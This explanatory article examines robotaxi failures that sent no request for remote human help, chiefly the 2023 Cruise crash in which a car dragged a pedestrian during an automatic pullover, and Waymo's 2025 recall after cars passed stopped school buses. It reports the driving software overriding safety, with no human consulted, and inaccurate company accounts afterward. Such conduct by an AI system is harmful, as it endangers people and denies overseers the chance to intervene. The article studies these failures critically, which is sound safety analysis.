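# Robotaxi failures that never triggered a request for human help

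## How a robotaxi decides to ask a person for help

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had about 3,000 of them in February 2026 and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 people were on duty at any given time to answer questions from the cars. They can help only if the car sends a question. Since 2023, robotaxis have dragged a pedestrian along a street, driven past school buses that had stopped for children, hit gates and poles, and entered flood water. In most of these cases, the software misread the scene or put its priorities in the wrong order and kept driving, so nothing prompted it to request help.

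### The parts of the system

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all of a vehicle's driving without a person at the wheel. The standard definition comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), by the engineering standards body SAE International. American regulators borrow freely from this document, which splits driving into subtasks: steering, controlling speed, detecting and classifying what is on the road, responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others.

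Engineers usually divide the software for the harder subtasks into perception, prediction and planning. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, followed the same division in a letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency asked for the predicted trajectories of other road users, the paths the ADS had planned, and any further perception data that would explain a decision.

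Perception turns raw data from cameras and other sensors into a labelled scene, with objects such as a truck, a cyclist or a row of cones across the right lane. Prediction estimates where each moving object will be over the next few seconds. Planning then picks a path and a speed that fit the scene, the predictions, the traffic rules and the destination. Real systems blur these boundaries, but the planner still relies on the labelled scene and has no separate view of the street. If perception labels a solid object as an empty bag, the planner will produce a sensible plan for a street with a bag in it, and nothing about the plan will look odd. An error can also start later, when the software labels everything correctly but prioritizes the wrong goal, such as clearing a traffic lane when it should stay still.

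A set of checks surrounds these parts, covering the equipment (a dead sensor, a lost network connection), the conditions (fog, a road outside the permitted area), and the difficulty of the scene. A check that trips can slow the car, stop it, pull it over to the side of the road, or send a question to a person. Some designs add a runtime monitor, a component that watches the driving software during a trip and raises an alarm when the output appears unreliable. Companies publish little about how they set these checks and responses. SAE International's document prescribes no method either, but it specifies that the ADS monitors its own performance at the higher levels of automation.

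### Why a Level 4 car should not need rescuing

SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0, where a person does everything, to Level 5, where the system can drive anywhere a typical human driver could. Waymo places its robotaxis at Level 4. A Level 4 system does all of the driving within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it was designed and approved for. When it cannot or should not continue a trip, it also handles the fallback, which ends with the vehicle in a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. The vehicle can stop on the shoulder of a freeway, but the definition also allows a stop in its current path, which can be the middle of a lane.

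At Level 3, a person has to stay ready to take over when the ADS sends an alert. At Level 4, nobody has to, so passengers can sleep. SAE International allows the maker of a Level 4 system to bar people from performing the fallback, reasoning that a human takeover could raise the risk of a crash.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts questioned seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that a truck's safety should not suffer if, for whatever reason, a specialist fails to respond to its request. The truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

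*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that a car that stops when it loses contact with remote staff must be relying on them. This seems half right. The trip relies on them, but a car that can park itself safely without advice has done what Level 4 requires. The objection applies only if the car cannot reach a safe stop unaided, a possibility the senator's staff also raised.

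A more serious difficulty is that a level describes what the maker intends. SAE International assigns levels by the role the design gives the system, regardless of how it performs on a given day, and notes that test results cannot determine the level. "Level 4" on a robotaxi therefore does not indicate how often the fallback works. The fallback also needs a trigger: a failure in the system or the vehicle, an approaching edge of the operational design domain, or a request from a user. The software must detect either of the first two before it can respond. If a car with healthy sensors misreads what is in front of it on a permitted street in fine weather, its own checks detect neither a failure nor an approaching edge of the domain.

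### One request, from the cones to the answer

Remote assistance is information or advice that a distant human gives to a driverless vehicle, which continues to drive itself. A help request is a question or request for guidance that the vehicle itself sends to remote assistance. A passenger who presses the help button also calls for a human, but this does not count as a help request here because the software played no part in detecting the problem.

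Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes an everyday case. A car approaches a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, which might mean a lane shift or a closure. The ADS detects the cones but can't interpret them confidently. This ambiguity triggers the car to send a remote agent a question about which lane the cones close.

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the system then matches the car with a free agent certified for that type of request. The agent can watch and rewind live feeds from the exterior cameras and compare them with a 3D picture of what the ADS has perceived. A signal between car and agent typically takes about 150 milliseconds each way for centres in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. Waymo says the whole exchange, including the time the agent takes to look at the scene and choose an answer, takes seconds on average.

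The ADS stays in control of the car while it waits for an agent to answer. New data usually let it resolve the problem first, and Waymo says this happens with the vast majority of requests. An agent who does answer may mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or, in the most complex scenes, propose a path. The ADS compares the advice with the current scene and then follows it, delays, or rejects it. If the ADS finds no safe way to continue, the car stops, and a roadside crew may have to collect it. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from another car.

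Other companies use different triggers. A Motional car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point stops safely, then sends an agent a description of the situation and its proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around a blockage. May Mobility's agents can suggest or approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour, so a vehicle can request help because its plan exceeds those limits, even when the scene is clear. SAE International's definition of remote assistance refers to situations that the ADS "cannot manage". AVSC (2023), an industry consortium, similarly uses "triggers" to mean conditions beyond what the system is designed to handle. Waymo describes a lower threshold, saying that its cars contact an agent when more context may help, "even if the ADS can confidently proceed".

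Waymo calls these extra requests a safety redundancy, which is fair for scenes that the software flags. They add nothing in other scenes, because the agents are not watching. Waymo says it does not expect agents to notice when a car needs intervention, and with one on duty for every forty-odd cars in the fleet, they could hardly do so. Tesla's operators see a queue of help requests and cannot connect to a car at will. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says its remote staff monitor the fleet, but they too get involved only when the ADS sends a request.

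### Remote driving and crash alerts

A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and can overrule the ADS. Remote assistance excludes all of that. BSI (2023), the British standards body, also excludes the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. Six of the seven companies told Markey that their remote staff do not drive the vehicles. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. An operator may take control of a car that is stationary or nearly so and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving, which lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training.

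The line between advising a car and driving it is disputed. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman argued that the company has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", though they are not full teleoperators. He has a point, because when a car waits for a yes or a no and then acts on it, the person who answers has made a driving decision, even if the car does the steering. The dispute matters less for silent failures, since the car never contacts an agent who could advise or drive it.

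A car also contacts people after a crash, but to report the collision rather than to request help with driving. When a Waymo car detects a collision, it is designed to send an alert within about a tenth of a second so that an operator can confirm what happened. The car should pull over with or without the confirmation. According to a Waymo help page, support staff will then contact riders through the car's speakers or by phone. In its letter, NHTSA asked separately when the system requested remote help in each incident and whether the vehicle had detected a collision. Contact with remote staff after an impact is therefore not evidence that the car requested help beforehand. Like a request for help, the alert depends on the software detecting a problem, so an undetected impact produces no alert.

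### Errors with and without a request

Whether a car drove wrongly is a separate question from whether it asked for help. Here, a car makes an error if it breaks a traffic law, hits something it could have avoided, or drives outside its operational design domain. The term does not imply legal blame.

| | The car sends a help request | The car sends no help request |
|---|---|---|
| **No driving error** | The software flags a difficulty and the car gets through it, perhaps after a delay | Ordinary driving |
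| **Driving error** | The software flags a difficulty, but the car still does the wrong thing, for instance after bad advice | A silent failure, if the software has not registered that anything is wrong |

SAE International gives an example of a help request that involves no error. A car detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over, and stops. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed after a short delay. A company whose cars did this constantly would need a lot of staff, but in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Koopman saw no safety problem in frequent calls. He worried about cars that should call but don't, because they are "driving confused without realizing it".

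A silent failure is a driving error during which the vehicle sends no help request because its software has not registered that anything is wrong. If a car detects a hazard but brakes too late and hits it, the failure is not silent, because the software registered the danger. The car sent no request only because no person could have answered in time. (Waymo says that requests are not meant for avoiding collisions.) A car that acts on the wrong priority without registering a problem does fail silently, even if it perceives the street perfectly.

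A car may also ask for help only after it has made an error. If it drives into deep water without detecting a problem and requests help once it is stuck, the drive into the water is still a silent failure.

### What the public record can prove

To place a real event in the table, we need to know whether the car sent a request, and outsiders often cannot find out. The information mostly exists, and Waymo says it logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle. But Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that incident-level logs were confidential business information, and his office reported that all seven companies had refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. NHTSA has legal power to demand more, and it asked Waymo for all video of remote assistance in each school bus incident, but such a demand does not make the evidence public. Federal crash reports also leave gaps, because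 a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anything may have no crash to report.

Each case below therefore carries one of three grades:

- **The record shows no request.** An investigator, a regulator or the company has stated that the car sent none before or during the error, or has published a log or timeline that establishes it.
- **The record does not say.** The available documents describe the error and leave the question of a request open.
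- **The car made a request.** A document reports one, as NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) does for a Waymo car that asked about a school bus in Austin that January, received a wrong answer and drove past. (The NTSB, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate.)

A record that doesn't mention a request for help does not prove that the car sent none, so it is not enough to move a case from the second grade to the first, even when a car drives briskly past a stopped bus and appears to have asked nobody. The writer of a recall notice has to describe the defect and the remedy, and may not mention remote assistance. A police officer at the scene would not know whether the car had sent a request. The lack of a mention might be somewhat stronger evidence in a crash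 report from Zoox, which told Markey that its reports would include whether remote staff had played any role, though that is the company's account of its own practice. Likewise, a report that remote staff spoke to the passengers does not show that the car asked for help, because the conversation may have begun with a crash alert or with a passenger pressing a button.

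## The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023

By October 2023, Cruise, a San Francisco company about 79% owned by General Motors, had run driverless taxis in the city for two years. On the night of 2 October, another driver knocked a pedestrian into the lane of a Cruise car, which then hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then drove forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

The public record of this crash is unusually detailed because Cruise paid for two investigations and released both. Cruise (2024) filed them as one document with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined why the car behaved as it did. Exponent worked from data that Cruise supplied, and Cruise blacked out many passages as business secrets. Stanford CIS (2024), a law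 school research centre, added that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the two accounts into one timeline and advised readers to assume that both show Cruise in the most favourable light. Under that assumption, which seems sensible, the admissions are more believable and the excuses need checking against the numbers.

### The crash, second by second

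A Cruise car with nobody aboard was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane of Cyril Magnin Street, which becomes 5th Street on the far side of Market Street. A Nissan Sentra with a human driver was waiting to its left. The light turned green and both cars pulled away. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal, walked across the Cruise car's lane, and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

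The table counts seconds from the moment the Cruise car's bumper touched the pedestrian. Nearly all the figures come from Exponent, but Koopman read the two lowest speeds off Exponent's graphs. Speeds are in miles per hour (mph). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds from contact | In the street | In the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The woman walks towards the junction | A lidar detects her, and the ADS classifies her as a pedestrian and starts to track her |
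| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crosses the Cruise car's lane | The ADS predicts her crossing; the car speeds up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | She is about to stop in the Nissan's lane | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan fit a collision, but the ADS does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | The car is doing 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | The ADS now tracks her only intermittently |
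| −0.78 | She lands face down in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | The car is doing 18.4 mph and does not brake |
| −0.25 | | The ADS commands braking and a slight swerve to the right, from 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | The ADS records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | The anti-lock brakes activate |
| 1.78 | The car stops | |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again and drags her | The pullover begins |
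| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's movement | The traction control activates |
| 5.8 | | A mismatch between the wheels triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | |

The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then reached 7.7 mph during the pullover. Exponent found no failed sensor, computer or actuator, and no software fault that could have contributed. Koopman therefore considers the crash a case of functional insufficiency, the engineering term for a system that works as designed but whose design is not good enough for the situation.

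### Whether the car could have avoided her

Exponent concluded that the Nissan caused the second collision by throwing the woman into the Cruise car's path. It added that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid her even if its software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. In a blog post about the findings, Cruise left out that uncertainty and wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her".

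Exponent calculated that, to miss her altogether, the car had to start braking no later than 0.78 seconds before contact, which is when she landed in its lane. Koopman infers that the car could have stopped in time if it had responded immediately. That is true, but only if "immediately" means no delay at all between her landing and the brake command.

His argument about the seconds before she landed is stronger. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and one of the Cruise car's cameras captured the first impact. By Exponent's figures, a command to brake hard within about 2.1 seconds of that impact would have kept the Cruise car from hitting her. The software sent the command much later, and the car slowed by only half a mile per hour before it hit her. It is hard to see how Exponent concluded from these figures that the collision may have been unavoidable. Perhaps its engineers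 assumed a slower reaction or gentler braking, but Cruise redacted most of the pages that lead up to the calculation.

Exponent also considered how a human driver would have responded. It allowed 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, plus more than a second of braking, and concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. It conceded that some drivers would have noticed the first impact and braked. Koopman objects that the standard of comparison keeps shifting. Exponent accepts that the car may speed up towards a pedestrian because it predicts so well, then excuses its slow response by citing the limits of human drivers. Comparing the car with a human driver may be right for assigning blame, but it is a poor guide to what a computer, which the industry advertises as quick to react, could have done after tracking the woman for half a minute.

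Koopman also criticizes how the car approached the crosswalk. It more than doubled its speed while the woman was walking across its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take any other action needed to keep the pedestrian safe. Koopman calls the acceleration a potential violation, and "potential" is about right, since the law allows other action and she did clear the lane. Whether or not the car broke the law, he argues that a slower car could have stopped in a shorter distance when something unexpected happened, as it did a few seconds later.

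Exponent's finding about the cause still stands. Without the Nissan driver, who fled, the woman would not have been lying in the Cruise car's lane, and the police report named that driver as the party most at fault. But a robotaxi has to cope with other people's bad driving, and Exponent listed the software's failure to anticipate her return to the lane as a contributing factor. It also accepted that braking earlier, even too late to avoid contact, could have made the impact less severe, though it did not calculate by how much.

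The late braking was not a silent failure, since the software did register an obstacle before the impact. The pullover is a different matter.

### From a lost position to a pullover

An ADS follows each object with a track, a running record of where the object is and how it is moving. The woman's track began to break up within a second of the Nissan's impact, as she tumbled over its bonnet and roof. The software last classified her correctly about 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. By then it was detecting an unknown object that it could not follow accurately. It also registered a patch of road ahead as occupied, and this triggered the brakes.

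After the bumper touched her, the software's collision detection system had to determine which part of the car had been hit. According to Exponent, it used the tracks of nearby objects from just before the impact. Those tracks depended on lidar, and the woman was by then so low and close that the lidar units could detect only a raised leg, bent up and out towards the next lane. Her track wrongly placed her at the side of the car, so the system recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had struck her and the left front wheel was about to run over her.

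The car braked because something was in the road in front of it, but a quarter of a second later it recorded a collision at its side. Exponent does not describe any check that would have compared the two results, although the redacted passages may include one.

The software had stopped recognizing her as a person, but that made no difference at this stage. The collision detection system distinguished vulnerable road users, meaning people outside vehicles, from motor vehicles and other large objects. It treated anything small or unidentified as a vulnerable road user, so it still put her in the right category. This cautious rule did not protect her because the car's response also depended on where it had been hit.

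The system estimated the severity of a collision from the likely injury, using the type of object, the location of the impact and other variables that Cruise redacted, and then chose how to stop the car. If it had recorded a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. The system treated a side impact as less severe and was programmed to respond with an "outermost lane stop", in which the car leaves the traffic lane and pulls over at the side of the road.

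Cruise has not published its full reasons for this rule, but two seem likely. A person hit by the side of a car usually ends up next to it rather than under it, and a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Koopman suggests that Cruise was also responding to criticism of earlier breakdowns, in which its cars had stopped and blocked traffic. The rule works only if the car labels the collision correctly, because a wrong label can make the car move when it most needs to stay still.

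It took one more error, in the car's map, to set the car moving. The car had stopped in the rightmost traffic lane, which met the location requirement for an outermost lane stop. But the software relied on a semantic map, which attaches meanings such as "lane edge" to places, and the edge of that lane was labeled wrongly. The software therefore did not accept the car's position as a proper stopping place, and the car moved off to find one. Exponent treats the side-impact label as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. On its account, though, it seems that either a correct impact label or a correct map would have kept the car where it was. Koopman concludes more generally that map errors are inevitable and a car has to be safe despite them.

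### Why it stopped after 20 feet

Throughout the pullover, there was evidence that something was badly wrong. The woman's feet and lower legs stayed in view of the left wide-angle camera from the collision until the car came to rest. The ADS briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. Two seconds into the pullover, the traction control activated because her body was resisting the car's motion. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

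The next morning, a NHTSA official asked Cruise whether remote assistance could detect that the pedestrian was trapped. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, answered yes and said the sensors could too. A chart of prepared answers, which The Autopian examined, also included the claim that the car detected the pedestrian "at all times". That claim is defensible only if "detect" means capturing her in raw camera images, because Exponent's evidence indicates that the driving software had no usable record of where she was.

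The car finally stopped because of a check on its equipment. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the other three, and after 5.8 seconds the accumulated difference put the car into what Cruise called a degraded state, a mode for driving with a malfunction. The blogger Dan Luu wrote in his notes on the Quinn Emanuel report that the car had flagged a failed wheel speed sensor, when a wheel was actually spinning on the woman's leg. The car took another three seconds to come to rest, although Exponent calls the stop immediate. Koopman points out that this delay fits a mode in which Cruise's cars slow down gradually.

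Without the false alarm, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block while searching for a place to stop. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive at the time, reportedly told colleagues that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet. The stop was lucky, because the wheel check was designed to detect mechanical faults, not a person under the car.

### What the remote staff saw

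Contractors at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona received the first report of any collision. Nothing in either investigation suggests that the car contacted them before it hit the woman. Within seconds of the impact, it sent them a recording. According to Luu, a three-second, low-resolution clip with sound arrived at 9:29 pm, the same minute as the crash. A sharper, 14-second clip followed at 9:32. It showed the collision but ended before the car pulled over.

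The staff also had a live connection, but accounts conflict about when it opened. Koopman says it opened within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still pulling over, apparently with a slight delay in the picture and sound. The best support for this is a Cruise employee's interviews with the remote staff about a week later. According to the interviewer's notes, one operator saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps, and another saw the car "already pulling over to the side". On 16 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise whether remote assistance had been connected when the car moved forward, and Cruise said yes.

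However, Cruise's chief operating officer, Gil West, told colleagues in a message the morning after the crash that the car had moved one to two vehicle lengths "before RA [remote assistance] connection". An analyst at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) later declared that Cruise had given her a different account on 3 October, that the car "immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance", which omits the pullover.

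West was repeating what he had heard in a meeting, so the operators' recollections and the later answer to the DMV probably deserve more weight, though they are not conclusive. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two operators only after Cruise had laid off much of its staff; one declined an interview and the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not determine exactly what the remote team saw that evening. Most likely, the connection opened during the pullover and at least one operator watched part of it.

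The Autopian asked why the operator hadn't stopped the car and whether there had been time to. The timings suggest there was very little. The car started moving 1.83 seconds after the impact, before anyone could have watched even a three-second clip, so nobody could have prevented the pullover from starting. If the live connection opened at five seconds, the wheel check triggered a stop less than a second later. Even with an instant connection, an operator would have had only about four seconds to understand the scene through a delayed picture, decide, and act. The investigations also don't establish that operators had a command that would stop a moving car. Emergency crews later told the operator to disable the car and keep it parked, but by then it had been stationary for several minutes. If the car had continued for the full 100 feet of a pullover, which takes about nine seconds even at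 7.7 mph, an operator might have been able to cut the dragging short.

### A crash notice without a question

The message to Arizona was an automatic crash notice, not a request for guidance on whether to pull over, and the car did not wait for a reply. Cruise told the DMV that the car had moved forward autonomously. Remote input came only after the final stop, when an operator confirmed the collision and spoke to the emergency crews.

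Based on that statement, the pullover belongs among the cases in which the record shows no request. The evidence is somewhat thin, because Cruise described the sequence of events but did not publish a log of the messages. The case also fits the definition of a silent failure somewhat awkwardly, because the software had detected that something was wrong. It had recorded a collision and allowed for the possibility that the other party was a person, but it had not detected any problem with pulling over. It had a label for the collision, a matching response and a map that indicated it should keep going, and none of these triggered a request for help.

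According to Exponent, the car's own software made the assessment that led to the pullover. Cruise's staff may have confused the notice with guidance. While preparing to brief NHTSA, Wood proposed to explain that remote assistance had characterized the crash as a "minor collision", for which the design response was a pullover. If he meant that a human assessment led to the pullover, he was mistaken, because the car moved off less than two seconds after the impact.

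Koopman considers this the central design failure. He argues that the car had enough recent information to suggest that it had hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her, and that it should have needed approval from the remote centre before moving again. The connection was fast enough that a wait of even ten seconds would have given the operators time to see the first clip and look through the cameras, and she would not have been dragged while the car waited. Exponent didn't examine this option, because Cruise had asked it to explain the crash and had excluded wider questions about safety systems. Koopman's argument applies even if the car could not have avoided the first impact, which is disputed, because the car had since stopped and had no urgent reason to leave.

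Koopman found other weaknesses in the response. He saw no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever called the emergency dispatchers, who were alerted by a bystander's call at 9:31. By 9:37, emergency crews were talking to a remote operator through the car. It also took hours for the people managing the crisis to learn what the operators had seen. At 3:45 the next morning, Wood worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had moved forward after its first stop, and told colleagues in the company's incident channel. Quinn Emanuel found no sign that Cruise had spoken to the operators before the interviews a week later.

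### The suspension and the recall

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose the pullover at a meeting on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video at that meeting, or tried to over a faulty internet connection. It also concluded that nobody had pointed out the dragging, although more than 100 employees had been told of it by then. The firm found no evidence of intent to mislead.

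The cars had stayed on the road after the crash. At a meeting the next day, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix to help the cars detect people very close to or underneath them. Vogt and West decided that the data did not justify it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an event too rare to be a useful measure of normal performance. Cruise then spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations to see whether the error could happen again. It stopped driverless operations on 26 October, two days after the suspension.

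In November, Cruise issued a software recall, a formal safety-defect filing with NHTSA that is remedied by a software or operating change, so the cars don't have to go back to a garage. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covered 950 driving systems. It describes a defect in the collision detection subsystem, the part of the ADS that detects a collision and selects the response. The response depends on who else is involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it appears, and in many cases the car pulls out of traffic. The subsystem could order a pullover when the car should have stayed still. Cruise wrote that this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path.

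The filing discloses the wrong label but overstates how hard the car braked before the impact. It says the car braked "aggressively" and still made contact. By Exponent's figures, the car slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before it hit her, and Koopman notes that the hard braking came afterwards.

Cruise responded by updating the same subsystem, and said that with the new version the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The software would still decide whether to stay or move. Cruise had already installed the update in its human-supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before returning that fleet to service. The filing doesn't explain how the new version distinguishes a person under the bumper from a person beside the door, so outsiders cannot judge whether it would work for a different body position or blind spot. Cruise reported that all 950 systems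 had the defect, so any of its driverless cars could have made the same mistake.

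## Why Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses

The Cruise car dragged a woman partly because its software prioritized leaving the traffic lane over staying still. Waymo's software had a similar priority around school buses in the autumn of 2025. Cars that had stopped or slowed for a bus drove past it while children were still getting on or off, because the software had determined that the cars might be in the way.

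An American school bus that is loading or unloading flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a stop sign hinged to the driver's side. Some buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar on the front bumper that makes children walk far enough ahead for the driver to see them. All 50 states require vehicles to stop for the lights and stop arm, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. In Texas, a driver who stops and then sets off again while the signals are still on has broken the law.

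Waymo explained the fault in its software recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to NHTSA that December. The four-page document gives only the company's own account, so it is much harder to check than the two investigations that Cruise released.

### A rule about getting out of the way

Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up what it calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. This is sensible in ordinary traffic, where a robotaxi should move if it is blocking a bus that is trying to pull out.

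On 20 August 2025 Waymo produced a software release that changed how the automated driving system predicts other road users' intentions. With the new method, the system sometimes calculated that a car yielding to a school bus might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle. The planner then applied the rule about priority vehicles, and the car moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

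Waymo does not say what the new method predicted in these scenes. It may have predicted that the bus was about to pull away, even though its stop arm was out. If so, comparing that prediction with the bus's signals would have exposed the contradiction, but the recall report does not describe such a comparison.

The decision contained two errors. The car was probably not obstructing anything, since a bus that is loading children is not trying to move. Even if it had been, the law required it to stay where it was. Only the false conclusion about obstruction was new in August. Waymo says the features that kept cars from impeding priority vehicles already existed, and caused this behaviour only after the prediction method changed. So the wrong order of priorities may have been in the software for some time, with no visible effect until another part of the system was updated.

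Waymo changed the ADS's priorities so that it no longer puts, in Waymo's words, "moving to avoid impeding vehicles" ahead of staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. The report does not say that Waymo undid the new prediction method, so the software might still wrongly determine that the car is blocking a bus, but the car should stay stopped anyway. This seems a sound fix, because predictions will sometimes be wrong, but it works only if the software detects the bus's flashing lights or stop arm.

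### Why the defect gave the car nothing to ask

Waymo's cars are supposed to send a help request when more context may be useful. A car with this defect already had the context it needed, since it had detected the bus and begun to yield. Waymo says that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions stayed fully functional as the car drove past, so an equipment check would have found no fault. The car was presumably allowed to drive on that street. The software had also found a problem, the supposed obstruction, but it had a rule for resolving it and ranked driving on above staying put.

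Waymo said the ADS determined that it "may be impeding" another vehicle, which suggests some doubt. A more cautious system could respond to that doubt by consulting a person before passing any stopped school bus. It is unclear whether Waymo had such a rule. In December 2025, NHTSA asked the company to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria the ADS or a remote agent uses to decide that a car may proceed. Waymo's answer does not appear to be public.

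The recall report mentions neither remote assistance nor help requests. Waymo left blank the field on NHTSA's form for any warning that can occur, but this is weak evidence that there was no warning, because Waymo also left the cause field blank and explained the cause elsewhere. The record therefore doesn't show whether the cars requested help in the events behind the recall. The mechanism makes a request unlikely, because a car already yielding to the bus's signals would not have needed to check whether they were active, which was the question a Waymo car sent in Austin in January 2026.

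### From the August release to the December recall

Most of the dates below come from the recall report. Waymo's Field Safety Committee and Safety Board are internal bodies.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the bus retracts its stop arm |
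| 25 September | First of 12 related citations |
| October | Waymo's engineers look into a rise in the number of passes, identify the behaviour and write a fix |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after an incident in Atlanta |
| 30 October | The Field Safety Committee decides to deploy the fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 November | The fix begins to reach the cars |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 related citations |
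| 17 November | All affected cars have the fix |
| 2 December | The Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

The recall covered all 3,067 vehicles that had run the affected software and could operate without a driver. Waymo estimated that every one of them had the defect, and Cruise had reported the same of its own fleet.

Waymo recognized only in hindsight that the 22 September event was the first. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing "increased rates" of passes, so they were responding to a pattern in the fleet's data rather than an alarm from a car. The fix reached every vehicle about two months after wide deployment.

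Waymo reported no collisions linked to the defect. It admitted that driving past a stopped bus may be riskier than staying stopped, but said the cars could still detect and avoid people. That is probably true, and it may help explain why nobody was hurt. But the law makes drivers wait because a child can step out from behind the bus, where neither a driver nor the car's sensors can detect anyone until very late.

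Waymo had already installed its software fixes by the time of the recall. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it, and whether it would stop operating at school pickup and drop-off times, as officials in Austin had requested. Her email was published as *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). Waymo announced the recall late on Friday 5 December. It said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

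### The Atlanta incident behind the federal inquiry

The investigation had begun with a video. School Transportation News reported in *Waymo Driverless Car Illegally Passes Stopped School Bus in Atlanta* that on a Monday afternoon in September, a woman in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a bus that was letting children off. Electrek places the incident on Briarcliff Road.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE25013), the first stage of a defect investigation. According to its opening document, *ODI Resume* (2025), the incident happened on 22 September, when the car, with no safety operator inside, came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. The car then turned briefly right to avoid the front corner of the bus, turned left across the front of the bus, and turned further left to drive down the road along the bus's whole left side. On the way it passed the crossing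 control arm, close to children getting off, and then the stop arm.

The Atlanta incident happened on the same date as the first known event in the recall report, but these were probably two separate events, though neither document confirms this. Waymo's car slowed to 5 mph and then proceeded, whereas NHTSA's car came to a stop. Waymo has precise speed data for its own cars and would be unlikely to write "5 mph" for a standstill. Waymo also says that it identified its event through field monitoring and does not name a city, while NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media. The difference in how they learned of it is weaker evidence, because a company and a regulator can find out about the same event separately.

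Waymo's explanation of the Atlanta incident also differs from the defect in the recall. According to TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, the company said the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign. If so, the car failed to register the signals, rather than yielding to them and then overriding them.

The explanation is plausible for the moment when the car stopped. From a side street on the right, the body of the bus would hide the stop arm, and the red lights face forwards and backwards along the road. The explanation is less convincing once the car began to cross in front of the bus, because the front lights should then have come into view, and the stop arm soon after. The crossing control arm was extended throughout. Once the car was in front of the bus, it had few good options, since stopping would have left it where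 children cross. It could have avoided the problem by waiting in the side street until it could tell what the bus was doing.

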